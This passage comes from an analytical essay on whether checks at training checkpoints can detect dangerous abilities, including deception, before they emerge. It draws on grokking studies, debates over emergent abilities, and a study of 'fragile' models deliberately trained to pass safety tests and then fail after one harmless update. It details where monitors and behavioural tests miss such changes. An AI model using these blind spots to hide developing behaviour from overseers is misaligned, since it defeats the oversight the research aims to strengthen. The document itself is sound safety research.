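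They call this argument highly speculative. Even if every circuit forms abruptly, deception may need many circuits that form at different times, and so may still develop gradually. In five-digit addition, the network learns each digit suddenly, but its overall ability to add improves in stages, so a test at the right moment would find some digits reliable and others not. The argument depends on whether deception is more like learning one digit or learning the whole sum, which experiments on arithmetic can't settle. In a later comment, Nanda thought reasoning was plausibly more like the whole sum, a mix of many circuits that each have their own transition, but he wanted much more evidence from real models.

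### An overseer at epoch 5,000

Gradual change inside a network helps an overseer only if they can recognize it at the time. Suppose an overseer pauses the modular addition run at epoch 5,000, about 4,400 epochs before the sudden improvement, and has to decide whether to let it continue. They have every checkpoint so far, along with the training pairs and the held-back pairs, but they don't know whether the network will generalize, or how.

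At epoch 5,000, the scores give the overseer little help in predicting whether the network will generalize. Training loss has been low for thousands of epochs and test loss is still high. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on only 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs. These memorized at the same rate but had not generalized by epoch 40,000, so their scores at epoch 5,000 would have looked much the same. The length of the plateau doesn't help either, because when Nanda and Lieberum cut weight decay to a hundredth of its usual value, the network still grokked but took about 60 times as long.

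The internal measures differ in how much the overseer would need to know before using them.

| Measure | Knowledge needed in advance | Trend around epoch 5,000 | What the overseer could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | The final key frequencies | Starting to fall | The circuit is beginning to work |
| Excluded loss | The final key frequencies | Rising | Training answers depend more and more on the circuit |
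| Highest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies | That the network computes with waves | Rising | Training answers depend more and more on some wave |
| Sparsity in the Fourier basis | That waves are the right way to describe the weights | Rising slowly | The network is favouring a few frequencies |
| Sum of squared weights | Nothing about the task | Falling smoothly | The network needs less weight for the same answers |

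The overseer can't compute restricted loss or the original version of excluded loss without the key frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million possible sets of five from the 56 frequencies. The overseer could instead take the highest excluded loss over all the frequencies, which would show at epoch 5,000 that the network was changing how it got its training answers. But the overseer would already need the idea of looking for waves, which Nanda and Lieberum got from the trained network's weights.

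Excluded loss also uses the test pairs, because the researchers fit the waves to the network's outputs on every pair. Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge this and think fitting the waves to the training outputs alone would probably be enough. If it weren't, the measure would work only where the overseer can list every possible input, and so can already check every answer the network currently gives.

To measure sparsity, the overseer needs to know only the right mathematical basis, meaning the set of patterns used to describe the weights. That is still a lot to know, because the same weights can be described in infinitely many bases, and the addition network's embedding would show no obvious structure in most of them. Even an overseer who happened to try waves could infer only that the network had found some regularity in the numbers, not that it would soon add them correctly.

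Using the sum of squared weights requires no such luck. If it falls while training loss stays low, the network is producing the same answers with smaller weights, which is a useful clue. But the sum can also fall without the network learning anything. Between about epochs 1,000 and 3,000, Nanda and Lieberum saw the weights of the neuron layer shrink until they matched the size of the others. Successive layers multiply together, so one layer's weights can shrink while the next layer's grow, leaving the output unchanged. For example, weights of 8 and 2 have the same product as weights of 4 and 4, but their squares add up to 68 instead of 32. Even when the fall reflects learning, the overseer can't tell from it whether the model is learning to add or to deceive.

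The overseer can always compute the sum of squared weights but learns little from it. Excluded loss is much more informative, but computing it requires already having most of the explanation. Even with the right measure, the overseer would need to know the danger level, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to find one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a general procedure for intervening in a training run. The developer defines an acceptable range for some quantity in advance, monitors the quantity at each checkpoint, intervenes if it leaves the range, and then tests the model again. No published system does all of this at scale. Defining the range in advance is especially hard when researchers derive the measure from a fully formed mechanism.

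Nanda and Lieberum couldn't explain everything about the addition network in hindsight either. They originally trained it for 50,000 epochs, and at about epoch 43,000 it went through another small, abrupt change. It began to attend to the equals sign, which it had previously ignored, and its test loss rose slightly. They had no explanation for this, and analysed the network as it was before the change.

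### Models that behave alike until the next update

The addition network's outputs contained evidence of the change, though finding it required knowing how to analyse them. But Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can give identical outputs on every input and still respond very differently to the next gradient step.

The definitions start from a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a question about how to build a bomb paired with usable instructions. A model is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robust to an update if it still produces none after one gradient step of any size on a given set of examples. The theorem is that static alignment doesn't guarantee robustness, and that no test using only inputs and outputs can establish robustness, even with unlimited queries. It holds for any non-empty forbidden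 set and any non-empty set of update examples, under mild mathematical conditions.

The proof uses the same freedom to rescale layers that makes the sum of squared weights hard to interpret. In a simplified case, networks P and Q each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. P has weights of 2 and 2, and Q has weights of 40 and 0.1. Both multiply every input by 4, so no test of their answers can distinguish them.

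We now train P and Q for one step, with a step size of 0.01, on an example in which an input of 1 should give 3. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight. Both of P's weights drop to 1.98, so P now multiplies its input by about 3.92, slightly closer to the target. Q's large weight barely moves, but its small one drops from 0.1 to −0.3, so Q now multiplies its input by about −12. Bakman and colleagues use matrices instead of single weights, which lets them choose a rescaling that makes the step produce a particular forbidden output.

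Passing a behavioural test at one checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the model even one step later, and an overseer can't use a long series of passes to show that the next stretch of training is safe.

Bakman and colleagues then produced the effect in two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained a "fragile" version of each to behave well before further training, but badly after a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. They measured how often the models responded safely to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests.

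| Model | Safe responses before the step | Safe responses after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Original Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so a developer using this test to choose between them would have picked the wrong one. The step also brought back private information that both fragile models had appeared to forget. In a separate experiment with Llama, the amount of hidden material that one step could release grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights the researchers trained.

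The researchers trained these models to have the flaw, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The effect also depended on the update. The fragile Llama still responded safely to 92.3 per cent of the harmful requests after a step on mathematics problems instead of general instructions. The method failed with steps a tenth of the usual size, because the models either misbehaved before the update or changed little after it.

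Ordinary training may also make some forms of the flaw less likely. In the two-weight example, weight decay combined with pressure to keep the product at 4 would gradually even out Q's weights, much as the layers of the addition network evened out. This doesn't rule out subtler arrangements.

The experiments also weaken the case for frequent checks less than the theorem might suggest. After the step, the fragile models failed the same tests they had just passed, so a developer who tested again would have caught the problem and could have undone the step. The danger is greater when a developer releases a model because it passed the final test, and customers will train it further. It is also greater if the step makes the model better at fooling the overseer, because the next test might then miss the change.

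Bakman and colleagues call for tests that use a model's weights as well as its outputs. One simple option is for an overseer to apply the next update to a copy of the model and test the copy before continuing training. The overseer wouldn't have to understand the mechanism, but would learn only about the updates they tried.

### Using one run to watch the next

Defenders of internal checks can accept that excluded loss came too late to help monitor the run it was derived from. But developers often train a series of similar models, so once they have analysed the internals of one, they know what to look for when monitoring the next.

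The other four addition runs give this reply some support, since their restricted loss and sparsity followed curves much like those of the main run. An overseer of the second run could therefore have tracked the highest excluded loss from the start and compared it with one complete curve. From that comparison they would have had a rough idea of the danger level, but not of when the network would reach it.

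Detectors built on small models might also transfer to larger ones, as Nanda and colleagues hope. For some traits, researchers can already choose a measure before the training they want to monitor begins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations. Researchers extract each vector from a written description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and then track it during fine-tuning.

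How well a detector transfers depends on how much stays the same between runs. In the five-digit addition task, Nanda and Lieberum found that the order in which the network learned the digits varied between runs, so one run was an imperfect guide to the next even with the same task and type of network. The developer would also have to let at least one model acquire the unacceptable behaviour, somewhere it could do no harm, and then work out how the model acquired it. If a dangerous ability first appears in the largest model the developer has trained, there is no earlier example to study, and smaller models may contain only some of the parts.

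## The view that the jump comes from how performance is measured

Accuracy scores each answer as right or wrong, so a model can get steadily closer to the right answers for a long time without scoring any higher. Accuracy then jumps when the answers become good enough to count, even if nothing in the model changed suddenly. On this view, an overseer who scored the same outputs more finely would see the gradual progress, and Hubinger's induction could rely on behavioural checks instead of internal ones.

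### Partial credit

The argument began in a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of score.

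Suppose a model produces a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰, while the average number of wrong digits is 10(1 − p).

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

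The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong digits falls evenly, but the share of fully correct answers rises by about 1 percentage point, then 9, then 49. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in four sizes of GPT-3 by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped between sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by how many symbols would have to change to make each answer correct, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under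 two all-or-nothing scores.

They also created a jump on purpose, using a family of networks that compress images. The error in the reconstructed pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to gain an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the emergent abilities reported so far in language models might be artefacts, not that such abilities are impossible. An article on the work from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

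Their evidence compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a checkpoint overseer follows one model through training. Smooth improvement across model sizes doesn't guarantee that a single model improves smoothly during training.

An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one for judging danger. If an attack on a computer system takes 50 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in about 8 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 61 per cent. That increase in real-world danger remains even if a finer score is used, but an overseer who tracked success per step could predict it.

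### Grokking in a linear model

The measurement argument works best for grokking in the model from *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023). A "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each has a single list of weights and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, which are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The student is too simple to contain separate memorizing and generalizing circuits, but its accuracy on new inputs can still rise sharply long after its accuracy on the training data does.

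The student's output is a number that is almost never exactly right, so the researchers count it as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold, ε. The loss, L, is the average squared error. On new inputs, the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance L, which gives an exact formula for accuracy:

accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L))

Here erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its centre. In the main experiments ε was 0.001 and the loss started at about 1, or 1,000ε, where the formula gives an accuracy of 2.5 per cent. Cutting the loss by 90 per cent, to 100ε, raises accuracy only to 8 per cent. Accuracy is 25 per cent at 10ε, 68 per cent at ε and 95 per cent at ε/4. Most of the rise in accuracy therefore comes after the loss has fallen by 99 per cent.

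The delay arises because the test loss lags behind the training loss. A limited training set covers some directions of the input space thinly. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they add fully to the loss on new inputs. Let λ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. If λ is below 1, the two losses fall at nearly the same exponential rate late in training, with the test loss larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)².

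For λ = 0.81 that factor is 100. Training accuracy reaches 95 per cent when the training loss falls to ε/4, and test accuracy gets there only after the test loss has fallen by a further factor of 100. For very small ε, Levi and colleagues derive a delay of

ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the delay about 83 times as long, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

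Nothing special happens to the student when its loss crosses ε/4. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", and say the same of a similar teacher-student example in *Omnigrok*. An overseer could predict the jump by plotting the test loss on a logarithmic scale, where it falls in nearly a straight line late in training, and extending the line to ε/4. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models, so a delayed jump in accuracy alone is poor evidence that a network has switched from memorizing to understanding.

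Levi and colleagues point out that accuracy is not an explicit function of loss in more general settings. Their result shows that the way performance is scored can produce grokking, but not whether it did so in the best-known cases.

### Modular arithmetic under finer scores

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) repeats an earlier observation that grokking often looks striking because researchers plot accuracy, and looks less remarkable when they plot loss. This explanation fits the linear student but not modular arithmetic. In the addition network, the test loss, which is a continuous score, stayed high until late in the run, and in the division network it rose for most of the plateau.

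Training loss can reveal changes that training accuracy misses. In a modular arithmetic run in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), training accuracy reached 100 per cent around epoch 1,000. Training loss then fell from roughly 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time accuracy on held-out data neared 99 per cent. An overseer could have seen from the outputs that the network was still changing. But a network that only memorizes can also lower its training loss by becoming more confident in its memorized answers, so the overseer couldn't have concluded from this fall that generalization was coming.

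A defender of the measurement view could blame the test loss, in which confident wrong answers might drown out small improvements. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested a version of this idea on a system that isn't a neural network. They used a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training example. Its best fit to the training data can be calculated directly, without gradient steps. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

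1. It fits the kernel machine exactly to the training data.
2. It calculates which combinations of inputs affect the predictions most, and records them in a table called the feature matrix.
3. It rescales the inputs to emphasize those combinations, then starts again.

Every fit is exact, so the training loss is zero throughout. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed high and roughly constant for about the first eight rounds. Then the loss fell and accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent. The loss was the squared error averaged over 61 possible answers, and averaging might have hidden steady progress on the correct one. The researchers therefore plotted the error for the correct answer alone, and it followed the same curve.

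The feature matrix changed much more gradually. In the finished addition system, the part linking the first number to the second has diagonal stripes, each with a constant value. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far this part was from perfect stripes, and the distance shrank at a nearly constant rate over the first ten rounds. The stripes also make the system work. When the researchers transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix, an ordinary kernel machine learned the arithmetic without any rounds of feature learning.

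In small neural networks trained on the same tasks, the feature measures also improved for 5 to 10 epochs while the test loss did not. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that such transitions are not generally a mirage, because neither training loss nor test loss predicts them.

They accept that measurement explains a different jump in the same system. When they compared finished models trained on different amounts of data, test accuracy rose fairly sharply once the training set included about 25 per cent of all the pairs, but test loss improved gradually. Measuring loss instead of accuracy therefore smoothed the jump across amounts of data, but not the jump during training.

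Their own measures would be hard to use during a first run. One compares the current feature matrix with the final one, which doesn't exist yet. The other requires knowing to look for stripes, and for multiplication these appear only after someone puts the numbers in the right order. Modulo 7, for example, that order could be 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the successive powers of 3. Multiplying two numbers then corresponds to adding their positions modulo 6, counting positions from zero.

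Excluded loss also comes from a network's outputs, so in that sense a finer behavioural score did reveal the addition network's hidden progress. But an overseer has to understand the model to use excluded loss, and the main attraction of the measurement view is that they wouldn't need to.

### Continuous scores in language models

Some jumps in language models also remain when performance is scored differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints during training, which is closer to what an overseer would do than comparing finished models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, all three models stayed at about 25 per cent, the score for guessing, until their loss on general text fell to about 2.2. After that, accuracy climbed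 gradually. The probability the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same point.

A third measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Du and colleagues found that the early improvement was of this kind, since the score was no better than 0.75 until the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had used smooth Brier scores as evidence that the jumps in Google's LaMDA models were artefacts. A smooth curve is weak evidence of progress unless the score has become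 better than a model would get by giving every option the same probability.

The MMLU result is less worrying for an overseer than a sudden leap, because frequent tests would catch the ability while it was still weak. But an overseer could not have predicted from the flat stretch when it would end. Models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss, so a developer who had seen one model reach that loss could watch for it in the next, as long as both trained on the same data.

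Differences between training runs can produce another kind of jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of many sizes, with hundreds of random starts, on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could handle the longer sums and those that couldn't. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst digit of each answer. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

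Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last layers in 80 ways and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached 25 per cent or more. The copies' loss on the answers also fell into two groups.

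An average over many runs would hide these splits, but a developer usually trains only one large model. If a few smaller models fail, the next one may succeed even if it hasn't crossed a size threshold. These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly each successful run learned.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes have also appeared in continuous scores and in the loss on individual examples within single runs.

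### Which jumps a finer score removes

A finer score removes a jump when the outputs were already getting closer to correct but the test gave no credit for it. This happens when every part of a long answer has to be right, as in long sums, or when an error has to shrink below a cutoff, as in the linear student. A finer score doesn't remove the jump when the score for the correct answer also stays flat, as it did in Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine and on MMLU before the threshold.

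Finer scores are still worth using for checkpoint oversight, because a developer can calculate them from outputs the model already produces. Suppose the probability that a model gives a particular forbidden response rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A test of 100 samples would probably catch nothing at either stage, but an overseer who tracked the probability would see it grow a millionfold. But the overseer would have to know which response to track, and an unchanged probability would not rule out a change like the one in the addition network.

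## Why behaviour jumps: theories of grokking and what they imply about gradual change

In the network trained on modular addition, the rotation circuit grew for thousands of epochs before the network's answers improved. We can't tell from this one example whether abilities usually form this way. Theories of why behaviour stays flat and then jumps differ on what happens inside a network before the jump. In some, the responsible mechanism grows throughout the plateau, so an internal check could measure it. In others, the network barely changes until random noise in training moves it into a new state, so even frequent checks would find nothing before then.

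### A task without partial credit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) provides the best mathematical evidence for growth during the plateau. It studies a task called sparse parity, in which each input is a list of n random signs, +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k signs matter. The toy network that checked whether the first three of thirty digits contained an odd number of 1s was solving a parity with n = 30 and k = 3. Barak and colleagues mostly trained their networks on new examples at every step, which rules out memorization, yet in almost every kind of network they tried, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

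On this task, a partly correct guess about which signs are relevant is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Suppose the relevant signs are the first, second and third, and a learner picks the first, second and fourth. Its product matches the true one only when the third and fourth signs are equal, which happens half the time, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as if it had picked three irrelevant signs. With 50 signs, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and all but the correct one give chance accuracy.

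The gradient is more informative than the accuracy. Barak and colleagues show this with a single neuron that adds up all n signs, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. They use a loss that falls when the output is large and the correct answer, y, is +1. Gradient descent then changes the weight on sign xᵢ in proportion to the average, over all inputs, of

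y · xᵢ · m(x)

where m(x) is 1 if the signs add up to zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A sign multiplied by itself is always 1. If xᵢ is one of the relevant signs, it therefore cancels out of y, and y · xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1. If xᵢ is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 signs. The average measures how closely each product follows the majority vote m(x), and the majority vote is more closely related to products of fewer signs. The relevant weights therefore get a stronger push.

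With five signs, two of them relevant, the first gradient step raises each relevant weight by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each irrelevant weight by 0.0625 times the learning rate. Barak and colleagues call this difference in strength the Fourier gap. The neuron is too simple to compute the parity, but its first gradient already distinguishes the relevant signs from the irrelevant ones.

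The gap is present from the start, but it shrinks quickly on larger problems, in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). A learner needs roughly n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from the random variation between examples. With four relevant signs, ten times as many inputs make the gap about 32 times smaller, and the learner needs about 1,000 times as many examples.

### Nearly all of training at 49 per cent error

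Barak and colleagues used an idealized network to follow a whole training run mathematically. The network divides the signs into k equal groups, each containing one relevant sign, computes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the k sums together. They proved that if k is at least 3, the network's error is at least 49 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, for almost all of the time before it reaches perfect accuracy. The fraction of that time with a lower error shrinks towards zero as the groups get larger.

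This happens because the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, while the irrelevant weights have an average gradient of zero. If every weight starts at 1 and k is 3, the three relevant weights stay equal, and their common value w grows at a rate of w². So w = 1/(1 − t), where t is training time in suitable units. The value w takes half a unit to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8.

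With 100 signs in each group, the error stays above 49 per cent until w reaches 3, at t = 0.67. It reaches zero at t = 0.99, when w passes 99, the combined weight of the other signs in the group. The network therefore looks as if it has learned nothing for about two-thirds of its training. With 10,000 signs in each group, it looks that way for about 97 per cent of its training.

This growth barely shows in the output, because the output is the product of three weak signals. While w is between 1 and 3, each group's sum agrees with its relevant sign about 58 per cent of the time and disagrees 42 per cent, a lead of 0.16. The final answer's lead is 0.16 cubed, or 0.004, which gives an accuracy of 50.2 per cent. A test would need hundreds of thousands of questions to distinguish that reliably from guessing. Someone who looked at the weights would easily see the change, since one weight in each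 group would have doubled and the other 99 would still be exactly 1.

### Evidence against a lucky search

A flat curve followed by a jump would also occur if training searched at random until it happened to find the right signs. Excluded loss rules out this explanation for the addition network. Barak and colleagues tested the same explanation for sparse parity in several ways, most of which did not require looking inside the network.

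Three results suggest that training is not a random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have finished very early, but none of a million did. Runs that started from the same initial weights finished at similar times even when they were trained on different random examples, while runs with different initial weights finished at very different times. The benefit of widening the network also levelled off, whereas a random search should keep getting faster with width because it would make more guesses at once.

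They then tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau, and its curve differed from the one they got when training on random answers. An overseer could use this measure in a first run because it doesn't require knowing which signs matter. Like the sum of squared weights, though, it wouldn't show what the network was learning.

Whether behaviour jumps depends on the network as well as the task. On this same task, networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons, each of which raises its total to the kth power, showed no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning.

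Barak and colleagues also proved that ordinary two-layer networks can learn parities if each batch contains somewhat more than n^k examples. At that size, the relevant signs stand out after a single step. This complicates Hubinger's hope that very large batches would make frequent checks manageable by reducing the number of gradient steps. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps by fitting more learning into each one, so an overseer couldn't assume that a number of steps between checks that was safe with smaller batches would still be safe.

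### Competition between stored answers and a rule

Sparse parity with fresh examples explains a plateau, but it doesn't involve the memorization that comes first in grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats grokking as a competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize. In the paper, an efficient circuit is one that produces large logits with little weight. Weight decay favours efficient circuits, as it favoured the rotation circuit in the addition network. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but is learned more slowly.

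To check that these conditions are enough, they ran a simulation in which the two circuits were fixed lookup tables. The general table had the right answer to every question, while the other was right on the training questions but confidently wrong on all the rest. Training could adjust only how much each table contributed. The general table's contribution began to grow substantially around step 2,500, and that table then replaced the other, with the usual delayed fall in test loss. The general table's contribution never grew when they made that table less efficient, and the delay vanished when they let both contributions grow equally fast.

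The simulation also shows how a gradual internal change can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. On a new question, the general table adds weight to the right answer and the other table adds weight to a wrong one, and the answer with more weight becomes the output. If the general table's share rises from 49 to 51 per cent, every test answer changes from wrong to right.

The theory predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient and above which the general rule is. This is because a memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a general rule covers new examples with no added weight. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers, using addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorize, and others on large datasets, so that they relied almost entirely on the rule. As predicted, the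 memorizing networks needed more weight to produce the same logits as the data grew, and the generalizing networks didn't.

They also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks added perfectly, then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing and their accuracy on the other pairs collapsed. The final accuracy dropped sharply at nearly the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, again as predicted. The drop also appeared on many other tasks.

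Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. In 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clearly partial generalization, including one with 83 per cent test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The theory allows partial generalization but does not require it, so these results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

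Ungrokking is a problem for an inductive argument that relies on earlier checks. The networks lost a general mechanism when the researchers removed training examples without adding any. If a model's good conduct depends on a general mechanism formed on broad data, later training on a narrow dataset could replace it with something that gives the same answers on that dataset. The developer would have to repeat earlier checks on inputs outside the new training data.

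Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar competition in networks that learned sparse parity from limited data. Before the jump, a dense group of neurons determined the answers and generalized poorly. Afterwards, the answers came from a small, largely separate group that generalized. This group took over after the weights of a few of its neurons grew rapidly, so the shift from one circuit to another isn't guaranteed to be smooth.

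Varma and colleagues are cautious about applying their theory to realistic models. It relies on a gap between a cluster of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and a cluster of efficient circuits that are learned slowly. The researchers expect models trained on ordinary text to contain many families of circuits that differ widely in learning speed and efficiency. In that case, performance could improve gradually through a series of intermediate circuits, and the sharp jump would be peculiar to tasks like modular arithmetic. Gradual improvement would help an overseer who tracks overall performance, though a particular ability could still depend on a single circuit that is learned late.

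The theory also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though more weakly, which would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay but takes longer.

### Fixed features first, new features later

Another account attributes the delay to how slowly a network changes its features, the quantities that its earlier layers compute and its last layer combines. At first the network mostly adjusts how it combines the nearly random features it started with. That can be enough to fit the training data but not to generalize. Later the features themselves change, and test performance improves.

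According to Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Kumar and colleagues proposed that the rate of this feature learning determines whether a network groks. Kumar and colleagues also found generalizing solutions with larger weights than the memorizing ones, and concluded that grokking doesn't always need a penalty on weights. This conflicts with the idea that generalizing circuits replace memorizing ones because they need smaller weights.

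Barak and colleagues proved that a network with any fixed set of features fails on some sparse parity, unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows with the number of possible sets of relevant signs. Small networks that solve the task must therefore have learned new features. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine also fits the account, since its test accuracy rose only after its feature matrix had changed.

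The account can't cover every case of grokking, however. Levi and colleagues' linear student has no features to learn, but its test accuracy still jumps late.

If feature learning does cause the delay, an overseer could measure how much a model's internal representations change between checkpoints without knowing what the model is learning. The change would be small while the model only recombined old features and would grow when it formed new ones. But a large model learns new features all the time, most of them harmless, so a rise would be a reason to look more closely but not to stop the run.

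### Smooth growth with little warning

On these accounts something grows before behaviour changes, but how much warning an overseer gets depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose a circuit's strength starts at 0.001 and doubles between checks, and the model's behaviour changes when the strength reaches 0.5. That happens at the ninth doubling, when the strength is 0.512. If the overseer's detector can't distinguish a strength below 0.05 from noise, it first registers the circuit after the sixth doubling. The overseer then gets three readings, at 0.064, 0.128 and 0.256, before the behaviour changes.

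On a logarithmic scale this growth is a straight line, but the detector registers only the last third of it. Checking twice as often would produce more readings within that third without extending it. A detector ten times as sensitive would detect the growth a little over three doublings earlier.

Steady doubling also makes it easy to set too small a safety margin. The repaired version of Hubinger's induction needs a limit, δ, on how much the measure can rise between inspections. Over the first five doublings, the strength never rises by more than 0.016 between inspections, but over the ninth it rises by 0.256, more than half the danger level. An overseer who estimated δ from the early rises would therefore set it far too low. Tracking the ratio between readings instead would show a factor of two every time, provided that the detector could pick up the early values.

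Some circuits may grow faster than this. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, each table's contribution is the product of two numbers that each grow in proportion to the other, so early on it doubles at a roughly steady rate. In the three-group parity network, each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of two others, and every doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how much of a circuit's growth time, from a strength of 0.001 to 0.5, is left when the detector first registers it.

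| How the strength grows | Time left, noise floor of 0.05 | Time left, noise floor of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount in each period | 90% | 99% |
| By doubling in each period | 37% | 74% |
| Like a weight in the three-group parity network | 2% | 20% |

In the last case, an overseer running nine evenly spaced checks with the less sensitive detector would see nothing, because the strength would still be below 0.01 at the final check before the behaviour changed. The calculation supports Nanda and Lieberum's suspicion that circuits with several interdependent parts accelerate as they form. If dangerous abilities depend on many parts that are useful only in combination, they could grow continuously and still leave almost no time between detection and use.

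### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, and many mean only that performance improves steeply. Zhao (2026) sets a stricter standard in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Researchers should first rule out effects of how performance is scored, then find an internal quantity that tracks the mechanism, and then test whether that quantity's change becomes sharper or more stable as the data, network size or other conditions vary. The distinction matters for checkpoint oversight because a first-order phase transition takes a system from one state to another without passing through stable intermediate states.

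Freezing is a familiar example of a first-order phase transition. Pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point because forming the first ice crystal requires crossing an energy barrier. Once a crystal forms, the water freezes suddenly. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) treats grokking as this kind of transition in small networks that learn a cubic polynomial or modular addition. Zhang and colleagues describe memorizing and generalizing in this theory as two separate stable states, with a barrier that a network has to cross to get from one to the other.

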